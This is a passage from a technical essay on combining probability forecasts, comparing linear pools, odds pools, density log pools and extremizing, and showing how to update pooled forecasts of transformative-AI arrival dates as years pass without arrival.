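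Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, modelled how experts arrive at their probabilities and derived a rule with a single adjustable parameter. On forecasts of 69 geopolitical events from more than 1,300 experts, it outperformed several widely used methods. The rule is an odds pool with an extremizing factor, so its success can't be credited to averaging log-odds alone. According to *Aggregating forecasts*, a summary of the research, the rule had a better Brier score than the mean, the median and a linear pool with a fitted correction, even though the forecasts did not follow the distribution the model assumed. The odds pool without extremizing also beat the mean and the median, but did worse than some of the more complex methods.

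A larger test compared the rules on 847 resolved yes-or-no Metaculus questions, half of which had at least 78 forecasters. It scored each rule twice, once with equal weights and once with more weight on recent forecasts. Lower scores are better.

| Rule | Brier score, recency weights | Brier score, equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Odds pool | 0.116 | 0.130 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.134 |
| Mean (linear pool) | 0.122 | 0.138 |

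The odds pool scored better than the mean with both sets of weights, by 0.006 and 0.008. Weighting by recency improved the mean's score by 0.016, twice as much as switching to the odds pool did. In a later check on 330 more recent questions, the odds pool still did better but by less, scoring 0.090 against the mean's 0.094 when both were weighted by recency.

A third formula, the geometric mean of the probabilities without rescaling, scored slightly better than the odds pool in the comparison, at 0.114, but its advantage disappeared in a later rerun. It isn't a coherent pooling rule, because its results for "yes" and "no" don't add up to 100%. It gives lower probabilities of "yes" than the odds pool, and Metaculus forecasters had tended to overestimate "yes". A rule can therefore score well because its bias happens to offset the forecasters' bias.

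Other studies favour the odds pool less clearly. In a 1978 experiment by David Seaver, 11 groups of four people answered 100 general-knowledge questions, and the mean and the odds pool performed about equally well. Their probabilities lay between 5% and 95%, a range in which the two rules usually give similar results. Turner et al. (2014), in *Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration*, adjusted each person's forecasts for miscalibration before averaging them in log-odds. This improved the Brier score by 26.7% over simple averaging and did better on 86% of the problems. But the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the adjustment from that of averaging in log-odds, and the adjustment requires past questions with known answers.

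According to Wang and colleagues, the vast majority of research on combining forecasts concerns single-number forecasts, such as next year's inflation rate, rather than whole distributions. This research supports simple averages. In a competition with 1,001 time series, the simple average beat the individual forecasting models, and in a much later competition an equal-weight combination came third for yearly data. In theory, weights estimated from past errors should do better than equal weights, but in practice they often do worse, which researchers call the forecast combination puzzle. Wang and colleagues also warn that averaging is unlikely to help much when the forecasts rely on nearly the same information.

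Cooke's calibration test used distributions and gives reason for caution about quantile averaging, but it doesn't show whether the linear pool or the odds pool is better. The Metaculus and geopolitical results don't show which is better for full distributions either.

### What carries over to one unresolved date

Whether AI arrives by 2050 is a yes-or-no question, so these results are relevant to the odds pool and the linear pool at a single date. They don't cover the density log pool or the years at which a pool reaches 10% or 90%.

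The sources of information differ as well. A crowd of 78 people contains many who have read different things and some who know much more than others, so a rule that gives more weight to confident forecasters can do well. Three compute models draw on few sources, most of them public, and a model's forecast may be narrow only because its author chose a narrow range for an input. Biological anchors isn't based on just a subset of the evidence behind Davidson's model. Where his model does contain Biological anchors plus something more, an analyst who believes the addition should give his model more weight. The odds pool helped in the nested-information simulation because nobody knew which forecaster had the most information, but here the analyst knows which model has more.

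The choice of rule matters most for extreme forecasts, but the Metaculus comparison contains little evidence about them. It used whole percentages from 1% to 99%, so no forecaster could veto an outcome by giving it zero probability. Compute models can give probabilities far below 1% for AI arriving in the next few years.

Researchers can compare pooling rules over 847 questions because luck tends to even out, but transformative AI will provide only one arrival date. If it arrives by 2050, the linear pool of the old compute forecasts (58.0%) and their odds pool (58.3%) would have almost identical Brier scores, 0.176 and 0.174. That single result wouldn't show which rule was better in general.

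Sevilla recommends the odds pool for people's overall opinions, but recommends averaging probabilities when the forecasts come from models with mutually exclusive assumptions. He and Mennen therefore disagree less about compute models than about expert forecasts. The main remaining difficulty is that the compute models overlap, which affects the choice of weights more than the choice of formula.

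The linear pool is the better default for compute-based models, mainly because it doesn't treat an extreme figure as strong evidence. If all three modellers were calibrated and each had useful information the others lacked, the linear pool would be too wide. But the known problem with two of these models is that they both underestimate growth, and neither pooling rule can correct that.

### A decision procedure

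An analyst who wants to combine compute-based forecasts can follow these steps:

1. Convert every forecast to the same event, starting year and cut-off date. Leave out any model that can't be converted, or report it separately.
2. Update the inputs that several models share, such as the growth of effective compute, and rerun the models. If that isn't possible, label the result with the dates of the original forecasts.
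3. Give closely related models a joint weight, then divide it between them. If possible, weight the assumptions on which the models disagree instead of the models themselves.
4. Keep some weight for the possibility that all the models are wrong, and state what the forecast assumes in that case.
5. Use the linear pool for models whose assumptions conflict. Use the odds pool for people's overall forecasts, after checking for zeros and careless extremes. Multiply the distributions only if their errors are independent and the shared prior is known.
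6. Calculate the other rules with the same weights, and calculate the preferred rule with different weights. Report all of them side by side.
7. If the results differ widely, identify the model and the dates responsible. Explain what that model would have to be right about for the more extreme result to hold.

The last two steps are easy to apply to the three compute forecasts of 2020 to 2023. The first three rows below weight the models equally, and the others give half the weight to the Direct Approach and a quarter to each of the two related models. No row includes the reserve in step 4. The medians come from straight-line interpolation or from averaging the published medians.

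| Rule and weights | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool, equal weights | 58.0% | 82.3% | 2044 to 2045 |
| Odds pool, equal weights | 58.3% | 82.9% | 2044 to 2045 |
| Quantile averaging, equal weights | needs full curves | needs full curves | late 2043 |
| Linear pool, related models share half | 61.0% | 81.8% | 2042 to 2043 |
| Odds pool, related models share half | 61.4% | 82.2% | 2042 to 2043 |
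| Quantile averaging, related models share half | needs full curves | needs full curves | late 2041 |

The density log pool is missing because the published percentages don't determine the models' densities. For arrival by 2050, changing the weights moves the result by about three percentage points, while switching between the linear and odds pools moves it by less than half a point. An analyst working on these dates should therefore spend more time on the weights and the growth inputs than on the pooling rule. For arrival within the next few years, where the models' probabilities can differ by a factor of 100, the analyst should give the rule as much attention as the weights.

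## Extremizing a pooled forecast

No average can be more confident than its most confident member, so neither the linear pool nor the odds pool gives extra credit when several models reach the same conclusion from separate evidence. Extremizing does this by multiplying the log-odds of the pooled probability p by a factor d:

ln[p\*/(1 − p\*)] = d × ln[p/(1 − p)]

Multiplying the log odds of a pooled forecast by a factor d is the same as raising its odds to the power d. For example, a pooled probability of 60% has odds of 1.5. A factor of 2 squares these to 2.25, which is a probability of 69%. A factor of 1 changes nothing, and a factor between 0 and 1 moves the forecast towards 50%, which researchers call anti-extremizing.

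### Why an average stays too close to the prior

Suppose two forecasters both start at 50%, and each sees an independent piece of evidence that is twice as likely if the event will happen as if it won't. Each moves to odds of 2, or 67%. Someone who saw both pieces would reach odds of 2 × 2 = 4, or 80%. The odds pool and the linear pool both stay at 67%, but extremizing with a factor of 2 squares the pooled odds and gives 80%.

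If n forecasters have fully independent evidence, the correct extremizing factor is n, because their average log-odds contain only 1/n of the total evidence. If they all saw the same evidence, the correct factor is 1.

Most cases lie between these two. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) describes a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Two experts each see a different flip, and both see heads. Each gives the next flip a 2/3 chance of heads, but someone who saw both flips would give it 3/4. Moving from 2/3 to 3/4 takes an extremizing factor of about 1.58, not 2, because the two flips partly repeat the same information about the coin.

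Satopää and Ungar (2015) generalize the argument in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*. A calibrated forecaster with no information always gives the base rate, while one with more information gives forecasts that vary more from case to case. The best combination of several calibrated forecasts uses all their information, so it must vary at least as much as the most variable of them. A weighted average varies less than that, unless it puts all its weight on one forecaster (or on several who always agree), so it stays too close to the base rate. The same is true of the median.

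*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014) adds a reason to extremize that doesn't depend on forecasters having separate information. Probabilities stop at 0 and 1, so random errors near either end push the average towards 50%. Suppose the right answer is 95% and three forecasters give 72%, 95% and 99.3%, which are equally spaced in log-odds. The mean of the probabilities is 89%, while the odds pool gives 95%. A linear pool may therefore need more extremizing than an odds pool of the same forecasts.

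### Extremizing an arrival curve

An analyst can apply the formula to the pooled cumulative probability at each date. The result is still a valid cumulative curve, because multiplying log-odds by a positive number keeps them in the same order. The median doesn't move, because the log-odds there are 0 and multiplying leaves them at 0.

All other dates become more certain. With a factor of 2, a 25% probability has its odds of 1/3 squared to 1/9, which is 10%, so the old 25th percentile becomes the new 10th. The old 75th percentile becomes the new 90th in the same way. In the two-model example, this gives:

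| Pool and factor | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds pool, factor 1 | 9.2 | 14.6 | 18.7 |
| Odds pool, factor 2 | 12.0 | 14.6 | 16.8 |
| Linear pool, factor 1 | 7.3 | 14.6 | 38.4 |
| Linear pool, factor 2 | 9.8 | 14.6 | 30.0 |

The odds pool's 80% range shrinks from 9.5 years to 4.8, although the two models' medians are 20 years apart.

Extremizing also lowers the probability of "never" when the pool puts it below 50%. If the pool gives "never" 10%, the odds of arrival are 9, and a factor of 2 squares them to 81, which leaves 1/82 ≈ 1.2% for "never". A factor of 1.5 leaves 3.6%. If the pool gives "never" more than 50%, extremizing raises it, for example from 60% to 69% with a factor of 2.

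Extremizing also changes the median conditional on arrival, though not the unconditional median. When both models in the example assign 10% to "never", extremizing by a factor of 2 removes almost all of the linear pool's probability on "never", so its conditional median moves from 14.6 years to 17.7. An analyst who wants to extremize only the timing should first set aside the probability on "never".

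### Why extremizing densities depends on the time scale

The analyst could instead raise the pooled density to the power d and rescale it to integrate to 1. If d is above 1, the result depends on whether the density is over years or log-years, whereas log pooling without extremizing gives the same result either way.

Extremizing a forecast in log-time puts more probability on later dates than extremizing it in years. The density per unit of log-time is t × f(t). Raising it to the power d gives t^d × f(t)^d, and dividing by t to convert back to years gives t^(d−1) × f(t)^d. Extremizing in years gives only f(t)^d, so the difference is the factor of t^(d−1), which grows with t.

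The difference can be large. Suppose AI has a constant 2% chance per year of arriving if it hasn't arrived yet, which gives a median of 34.7 years. With a factor of 2:

- Extremizing the density in years gives a constant 4% chance per year and a median of 17.3 years.
- Extremizing the density in log-years gives a median of 42.0 years.
- Extremizing the cumulative probabilities leaves the median at 34.7 years on either scale.

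Putting probability on "never" makes the problem worse, because "never" has a probability but no density. Suppose the same curve leaves 10% for "never". Squaring both the density and the probability of "never", then rescaling, gives "never" 55% if the density is per year and 94% if it is per month. The two-stage method used earlier for the density log pool, which combines the chance of arrival separately from the dates, removes this dependence on units, but the result still depends on the choice between years and log-years. The date-by-date method is therefore safer for arrival curves.

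### The neutral point

The formula so far pushes forecasts away from 50%, which is right only if the forecasters started there. For a different starting probability, or neutral point, p₀, the formula becomes

extremized log-odds = log-odds of p₀ + d × (pooled log-odds − log-odds of p₀)

Suppose the pooled probability of arrival by some date is 40%, which is odds of 0.667. Extremizing away from 50% with a factor of 2 changes the odds to 0.667² = 0.444, or 31%. Extremizing away from a prior of 20%, which has odds of 0.25, changes them to 0.667²/0.25 = 1.78, or 64%. In the second case, the evidence had already raised the forecasters from 20% to 40%, so more evidence of the same kind should raise them further. Satopää and Ungar similarly argue that in a region where it rains on 20% of days, an average forecast of 30% should move up, not down towards zero.

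A medical example from Neyman shows how large an error the wrong neutral point can cause. A disease affects 0.1% of people, and a test is ten times as likely to be positive for someone who has it. One positive test raises the probability to about 1%. If two doctors each see a different positive test, both say 1%, and so does their pool. If the tests are independent, the correct probability is 9.1%, and extremizing by a factor of 2 with a neutral point of 0.1% gives that result. With a neutral point of 50%, the same factor gives 0.01%, which is lower than the disease's rate in the general population despite two positive tests. If the tests always produce false positives together, as Neyman warns they might, the probability should stay at 1%.

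A neutral point of 50% at every date makes little sense as a starting belief for an arrival curve, because it would mean an even chance that AI has already arrived and an even chance that it never will. The neutral point should rise with time. One candidate is the semi-informative priors model from Epoch AI's review (6% by 2030, 11% by 2050 and 20% by 2100). The table applies a factor of 2 to the odds pool of the three compute forecasts of 2020 to 2023, only two of which are available for 2030.

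| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds pool | 10.2% | 58.3% | 82.9% |
| Factor 2, neutral point 50% | 1.3% | 66.2% | 95.9% |
| Factor 2, semi-informative neutral curve | 16.9% | 94.1% | 98.9% |

For 2030, extremizing moves the forecast in opposite directions depending on which of the two neutral points is used. There is no strong reason to treat either point as the three modellers' common starting belief.

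Extremizing relative to a neutral curve can also make the cumulative probability fall over time, which a valid forecast can't do. Suppose the neutral curve rises from 10% by 2040 to 30% by 2050, while the pool rises only from 40% to 45%. Extremizing by a factor of 2 then gives 80% by 2040 and 61% by 2050. To avoid this, the pool's log-odds must rise at least (d − 1)/d times as fast as the neutral curve's, where d is the extremizing factor, so a factor of 2 requires them to rise at least half as fast.

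### How large a factor

In the geopolitical forecasting study described earlier, Satopää and colleagues found that the best extremizing factor was between 1.16 and 3.92. That range is wide enough to turn a pooled 70% into anything from 73% to 97%. They also estimated it from questions whose answers they already knew, so it may partly fit the quirks of those questions.

Neyman and Roughgarden derived a factor from theory instead. They looked for the one that does best in the worst case, whatever the experts' information happens to be, under four assumptions:

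- The experts forecast a quantity such as GDP growth, and squared error measures accuracy.
- The analyst knows the prior.
- The analyst pushes the average away from the prior by a fixed factor.
- The experts' information has diminishing returns, in a precise sense the paper calls "projective substitutes". Roughly, learning what one more expert knows makes it easier to predict what the others believe.

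The last assumption rules out cases like the earlier card game, where each player knows little but the two together know everything. The resulting factor is 1.29 for two experts and about 1.42 for three, and it approaches √3 ≈ 1.73 as the number of experts grows. With three experts, the average is guaranteed to capture at least 52% of the improvement over the prior that someone with all their information would achieve. Extremizing raises this guaranteed minimum to about 60%.

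The factor stays well below the number of experts because the analyst doesn't know how much their information overlaps. Two extreme cases from the paper show the trade-off, one where three experts see separate signals and one where they all see the same signal. The figures are shares of the best possible improvement over the prior, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Factor | Separate signals | Same signal |
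|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 100% |
| 1.42 | 72% | 83% |
| 2 | 89% | 0% |
| 3 | 100% | −300% |

Extremizing three copies of one opinion by a factor of 2 is no better than ignoring the experts, and a factor of 3 is far worse. The harm from extremizing too much grows quickly, so an analyst who isn't sure how much the experts' information overlaps should choose a small factor.

Large factors were also risky in tests on Metaculus questions. In the 847-question comparison described earlier, extremizing the odds pool with a factor of 2.5 improved the recency-weighted Brier score slightly, from 0.116 to 0.115, but worsened the log loss from 0.370 to 0.386. (Log loss is the negative of the logarithmic score, so lower is better.) The two scores moved in opposite directions because log loss penalizes confident mistakes much more. A factor of 2.5 turns 90% into 99.6%. If the event then doesn't happen,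 the squared error rises only from 0.81 to 0.99, while the log loss rises from 2.3 to 5.5.

A later test on 899 resolved Metaculus questions tried smaller factors, again with recency weights:

| Method | Neutral point | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds pool | none | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Factor 1.55, chosen with hindsight | 50% | 0.111 | 0.350 |
| Neyman and Roughgarden's factor | 50% | 0.111 | 0.351 |
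| Neyman and Roughgarden's factor | 36% | 0.106 | 0.340 |

The theoretical factor did as well as the one fitted to the data, although the theorem does not cover its use on log-odds. Moving the neutral point to 36%, the share of these questions that resolved "yes", improved the Brier score about as much as extremizing did. But a forecaster would not have known that share exactly in advance.

The benefit of extremizing may not last. Metaculus measured its crowd as 22% underconfident before 2020 and 4% underconfident afterward. In one check, over roughly the last 200 questions, extremizing each forecast by a factor fitted to the previous 100 questions did about as well as not extremizing.

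### Extremizing compute models

Satopää and Ungar's experiments show how much of the gain from extremizing depends on forecasters having separate information. They simulated five forecasters, first with no overlap in their information and then with high overlap. They also built two pairs of regression models that predicted the strength of concrete from its ingredients and age. Each model used four of the eight inputs. The models in one pair shared no inputs, and those in the other shared two. The last column compares the extremized average with the best weighted average.

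| Case | Best factor | Reduction in squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Five forecasters, no overlap | 5.01 | 72% |
| Five forecasters, high overlap | 1.30 | 2% |
| Two concrete models, no shared inputs | 1.70 | 15% |
| Two concrete models, two shared inputs | 1.44 | 4% |

They conclude that forecasts from close collaborators need little extremizing, while forecasts from very different sources need a lot.

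In their simulation model, the best factor for n forecasters is n / (1 + (n − 1)r) if every forecaster has the same amount of information and every pair shares the same fraction r of it. For three forecasters, the factor is 3 with no overlap, 1.5 if they share half of their information and about 1.15 if they share 80%. Because the compute models have so many inputs in common, 80% seems a more reasonable guess than zero. With a neutral point of 50%, a factor of 1.15 moves the odds pool's probability of arrival by 2050 from 58.3% to 59.6%. Giving the two related models a joint weight changed that probability more.

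Satopää and Ungar consider any weighted average a poor choice, even when the analyst has only a set of forecasts for one unknown outcome. But their argument assumes that each forecast is calibrated given its own information, and two of the three compute forecasts underestimated the growth of effective compute. Extremizing treats agreement between the models as evidence, even when it comes from a shared mistake. With a factor of 2 and a neutral point of 50%, extremizing cuts the pooled probability of arrival by 2030 from 10% to 1.3%, although the growth data suggest that the forecasts were already too low.

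A factor below 1, which makes the pooled forecast less extreme, may be justified. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) examines when an average should become less extreme. Some of the researchers who promoted extremizing later found data sets where the best factor was below 1, presumably because the original judgments were too extreme. Modellers can also make forecasts too extreme by choosing narrow ranges for uncertain inputs. A factor of 0.8 raises the compute pool's probability of arrival by 2030 from 10% to 15% and its probability of no arrival by 2100 from 17% to 22%.

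Anti-extremizing widens the forecast in both directions, but the known error in the compute models is in one direction. Updating the growth rate is a better way to correct the early years, and explicitly reserving some probability for the case where all the models are wrong is easier to defend than a factor of 0.8 with no track record. The sensible default for these models is therefore a factor of 1. A modest factor, perhaps 1.2 to 1.5, suits a pool of personal forecasts from people who worked separately, provided the analyst can state the probability those people started from.

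## Updating the pool as years pass without arrival

The three compute forecasts date from 2020 to 2023, and each gave AI some chance of arriving in years that have since passed. Anyone who pools them now has to remove that probability. This is simple for one model, but for several the result depends on the pooling rule, and often on whether the analyst updates the models before or after combining them.

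### Truncating one model

Truncation drops the years that have passed and rescales the rest of the distribution to total 1. If F is the original cumulative probability and s is today's date, the updated probability of arrival by a later date t is

F(t | no arrival by s) = (F(t) − F(s)) / (1 − F(s))

The denominator is the model's survival probability, the chance it originally gave to AI not having arrived by now.

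The earlier forecast gives a 10% chance of arrival by 2035, 50% by 2045, 70% by 2070 and 80% ever. If 2035 passes without arrival, the chance of arrival by 2045 falls to 40/90 ≈ 44%, and the median moves from 2045 to about 2051. The chance of "never" rises from 20% to 22%, and to 20/50 = 40% if 2045 also passes without arrival. Removing the years that have passed (truncation) never changes the ratio between the probabilities of two remaining outcomes, and it never makes the median earlier.

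In the two-model example, suppose that 12 years have passed and the analyst wants the chance of arrival by year 15:

| | Fast model | Slow model |
|---|---|---|
| Survival probability at year 12 | 25.2% | 96.4% |
| Chance of arrival by year 15, original | 95.2% | 6.7% |
| Chance of arrival by year 15, after truncation | 81.1% | 3.2% |

### New weights for the linear pool

Averaging the truncated figures with the original 50:50 weights gives a 42% chance of arrival by year 15, given no arrival by year 12. Truncating the linear pool gives a different answer. Its cumulative probability was 39.2% by year 12 and 51.0% by year 15, so the chance is (51.0 − 39.2)/(100 − 39.2) ≈ 19%.

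Under the mixture reading, the pool's weights must change as years pass without arrival, and a simulation shows by how much. If the analyst draws 5,000 dates from each model and deletes every date before year 12, about 1,260 remain from the fast model and 4,820 from the slow one. About 1,020 of the fast model's remaining dates and 150 of the slow model's fall before year 15, which together make up 19% of all remaining dates. The fast model accounts for 21% of the remaining dates, so the weights must change from 50:50 to about 21:79.

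The general rule is survival reweighting, which is Bayesian model averaging with "no arrival yet" as the data. Each model's new weight is its old weight times its survival probability, rescaled:

new wᵢ = wᵢ(1 − Fᵢ(s)) / [w₁(1 − F₁(s)) + … + wₙ(1 − Fₙ(s))]

Pettigrew (2016), in *On the accuracy of group credences*, credits the general form, which works for any evidence, to the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, and the exceptions to Albert Madansky. With fixed weights, updating before linear pooling gives the same result as updating after it only if one model has all the weight, the models' updated probabilities for the question are the same, or the models assigned the evidence the same probability.

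Whether to reweight depends on when the analyst chose the weights. If they chose 50:50 at the start, the weights should now be 21:79. If they chose 50:50 in year 12, knowing that AI had not arrived, the weights already include that information, so 42% is the right answer and reweighting would count the same evidence twice.

Some philosophers think these shifts are too abrupt. Pettigrew discusses an objection by Julia Staffel about two pollsters, Nate and Ann, with equally good records over long careers. Ann gives an event 80%, Nate gives it 20%, and it happens. Their weights go from 50:50 to 80:20 after one event, so if Ann then gives another event 90% and Nate gives it 10%, the pool is 74%.

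Pettigrew replies that one bad forecast by Ann can restore the balance, and that ordinary Bayesian updating can shift probabilities just as sharply. Suppose a coin lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time, and the two possibilities start out equally likely. After 1,000 tosses with 500 heads, they are still equally likely, but one more head makes 80% four times as likely as 20%.

His first reply is less helpful for arrival dates. Each year without arrival favours the model that gave arrival in that year the lower chance, which in the two-model example is always the slow one. Only other evidence can move the weights back. Suppose the fast model had given a 40% chance to compute growth as fast as developers achieved, and the slow model 5%. Multiplying these by the survival probabilities gives 0.101 and 0.048, so the weights become 68:32 in favour of the fast model. Whether the large shift is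 justified depends on whether the original weights were probabilities that each model was right.

### External Bayesianity

Genest, McConway and Schervish, in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*, ask whether a panel of experts should combine its opinions before or after learning the result of an experiment. A pooling rule is externally Bayesian if the order makes no difference. The term comes from Madansky's 1964 work. The definition assumes that the experts agree on the likelihood, which is the probability of the result under each possible state of the world.

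For arrival dates, the models do agree. If AI arrives in year 8, the probability of observing no arrival by year 12 is 0, and if it arrives in year 20, the probability is 1. Call this likelihood L(t). Updating model i changes its density to fᵢ(t) × L(t), divided by its survival probability. The weighted geometric mean of the updated densities is then

f₁(t)^w₁ × … × fₙ(t)^wₙ × L(t)^(w₁ + … + wₙ), divided by a constant

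If the weights add up to 1, L(t) appears once, as it would if the analyst had pooled first and updated afterwards. Rescaling removes the constant, including all the survival probabilities. The density log pool therefore gives a 56% chance of arrival by year 15 whether the analyst pools or updates first.

*A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* (Genest, 1984) proves that, under certain regularity conditions, the logarithmic pool is the only formula that gives the same result whether forecasts are updated on shared evidence before or after pooling. *Composite Bayesian inference* (Roche, 2019) separates this property from a weaker one, that eliminating some outcomes leaves the ratios between the others unchanged. Dropping past years needs only the weaker property, so it works even if two models each have a weight of 1. The likelihood of no arrival so far is 0 for past years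 and 1 for later ones, and squaring changes neither number. But if a new result is three times as probable under one date as under another, pooling two models with weights of 1 would make it nine times as probable.

Pettigrew and Weisberg prove that if two people each update on their own, different evidence and then pool geometrically over the full list of outcomes, the result is the same as pooling their starting beliefs and updating on all the evidence together. In practice, this means that truncating just one model is enough in a log pool of densities, because that model's zero density for past years makes the pooled density zero there too. In a linear pool, the untruncated model would still put probability on those years.

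### The odds pool depends on the order

The odds pool gives 27% if the analyst truncates each model before pooling and 39% if they truncate the pooled curve. It is externally Bayesian for a single yes-or-no question only if the models agree on how strongly the evidence bears on "yes" and "no". They disagree here because "arrival by year 15" includes some dates that are now impossible and some that are not, so the strength of the evidence depends on how each model had spread its probability over those years.

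If AI has not arrived by year 12, the fast model's odds of arrival by year 15 fall to 21.5% of their previous value, because only 21.5% of its probability of arrival by year 15 was after year 12. The slow model's odds fall to 46.2% of their previous value. Pooling the updated odds multiplies the odds pool's original odds of 1.19 by the geometric mean of these two factors, 31.5%, giving odds of 0.376, or a 27% probability. Updating the pooled curve directly gives odds of 0.647, or 39%, because 54.2% of its probability of arrival by year 15 was after year 12.

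*A Bayesian Aggregation Paradox* describes the general problem that there is no objective way to turn an update over three outcomes into an update over two, because the result depends on the prior probabilities of the merged outcomes. One reply gives a simpler case of a coin that either is fair, always lands heads, or always lands tails. Seeing heads is evidence against "fair" if the only alternative is "always heads", but evidence for it if the only alternative is "always tails".

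Quantile averaging depends on the order too. The full comparison after 12 years is:

| Rule | Order or weights | Chance of arrival by year 15 | Median, years from original forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | weights 21:79 | 19% | 27.3 |
| Linear pool | weights kept at 50:50 | 42% | 16.6 |
| Density log pool | either order | 56% | 14.6 |
| Odds pool | update, then pool | 27% | 16.6 |
| Odds pool | pool, then update | 39% | 15.7 |
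| Quantile averaging | update, then pool | 8% | 21.9 |
| Quantile averaging | pool, then update | 13% | 20.9 |

The linear pool's median has risen from 14.6 years at the start to 27.3 now, past the gap between its two humps. The density log pool's median has moved by less than three years.

### The price of external Bayesianity

The density log pool does not satisfy marginalisation, and it also cannot reduce the influence of a model that has predicted badly. The survival probabilities cancel out of the formula, so the fast model keeps its weight even though it gave a 75% chance to an arrival that did not happen.

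The gap between the two pools' forecasts grows as more years pass without arrival. The fast model gives a 99.96% chance that AI arrives by year 20. If it hasn't arrived by then, the linear pool reduces that model's weight to 0.05% and gives a 10% chance of arrival within the next three years. The density log pool gives an 87% chance for the same period.

The obvious objection to external Bayesianity is that a forecaster who expected the evidence deserves more trust than one who didn't. Pettigrew's formal argument for this starts with a theorem about accuracy, as measured by scores that reward honest probabilities. If a group's probabilities are not a weighted average of its members' probabilities, there is a weighted average that every member expects to be more accurate. For example, the density log pool originally gave a 5.1% chance of arrival by year 5, while the fast model gave 4.8% and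 the slow one 0.6%. Under both models, 4.8% has a better expected Brier score than 5.1%.

He also accepts that individuals and groups should both update by Bayes' rule. Those commitments usually conflict with keeping the weights fixed, so he lets the weights change. His argument treats a group's probabilities as a summary of its members' opinions. He distinguishes this summary from the knowledge spread among the members, as when two historians each find one of two documents that together prove a theory, and neither knows about the other's find. The theorem therefore gives less support to an analyst who thinks each compute model contains separate knowledge.

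In *Combining Evidence*, Evans and Guo (2022) also favour the linear pool because, unlike other rules, it preserves a consensus about the evidence.

The weights in a logarithmic pool can change too. de Carvalho and colleagues put a probability distribution on the weights and let data revise it. They tested this on four experts' estimates of how reliable a component was, after it had succeeded in 9 of 10 trials. The weights hardly moved from 25% each. The expert with the worst estimate, 70%, still had a weight of 23%. The linear pool, which multiplies each weight by the probability that expert gave the data, would have cut it to about 19%. A logarithmic pool with changing weights is no longer the fixed-weight rule that Genest's theorem covers.

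#### Is marginalisation worth keeping?

Dennis Lindley, a Bayesian statistician, argued in 1983 that marginalisation is a flawed requirement. One reason to agree is that a model's full distribution contains information that its probability for a single event lacks. For example, after 12 years without arrival, the truncated models give 81.1% and 3.2% for arrival by year 15, but calculating the linear pool's 19% also requires the probability each model gave to arrival in the first 12 years.

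This weakens the case for marginalisation as a principle, but it doesn't show that the density log pool uses the extra information well. That pool depends on how the models spread probability over the remaining dates, and not on how well they predicted the past ones. Elkin and Pettigrew (2025) conclude in *Opinion Pooling* that no single rule suits every purpose. For rival models, learning which one is failing seems more valuable than getting the same result whether we update before or after pooling.

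### The compute forecasts

These differences are large in the two-model example because most of the fast model's probability fell in the first 12 years. The compute forecasts had much less probability before 2027. Linear interpolation from each forecast's starting year to its first published point gives about 5.6% for biological anchors, 6.7% for the compute-centric model and 15.4% for the Direct Approach. These are rough guesses, since forecast curves rarely start as straight lines.

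With these figures, updating changes the equal weights to 35%, 34% and 31%, and the linear pool's probability of arrival by 2050 falls from 58% to 54%. Keeping the weights equal also gives 54%, as does the odds pool, whether pooling comes before or after updating. The probabilities of arrival in the past years were similar across the three models, so Madansky's third exception nearly applies.

Truncation moves the forecast later, but correcting two of the models, which underestimated growth, would move it earlier. Survival reweighting also gives slightly more weight to biological anchors, one of those two models. A model can gain weight simply because it predicts a late arrival, even when its inputs have already proved wrong. An analyst who only truncates the old forecasts may therefore end up with a worse forecast than before.

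### Refreshing an old pooled forecast

1. Confirm that the event has not happened, using the definition in the original forecast. If people disagree about whether it has, truncation isn't safe until the analyst settles on a stricter definition.
2. Rerun each model with updated inputs where possible. A rerun that starts from today's compute needs no truncation.
3. Discard a model if a central input has failed and the analyst can't rerun it, or if its author has replaced it with a newer version for the same event. Truncation only removes past years, and the remaining curve still contains the error.
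4. Be wary of a model whose survival probability has fallen below about 5%. That threshold is a judgement, but what remains of such a model is a thin tail, whose shape its author may have chosen for convenience. If the fast model were a lognormal curve (a bell curve in log-years) with the same median and a similar width, its survival probability at year 20 would be 1.0% instead of 0.04%, about 24 times as high. At year 12 the two curves give 27% and 25%, so truncation is still reasonable.
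5. Apply the same standard to slow models and fast ones. Discarding only the models that expected AI too soon would bias the pool towards late dates.
6. Truncate the remaining models at today's date. For the linear pool, multiply each weight by the model's survival probability since the date when the analyst chose the weights, then rescale. For the odds pool, truncate each forecast before pooling, so that the inputs are what each forecaster would now say. If the forecasters are available, asking them again is better.
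7. Report the old and new results together, and show separately how much of the change came from corrected inputs, discarded models and the passage of time.
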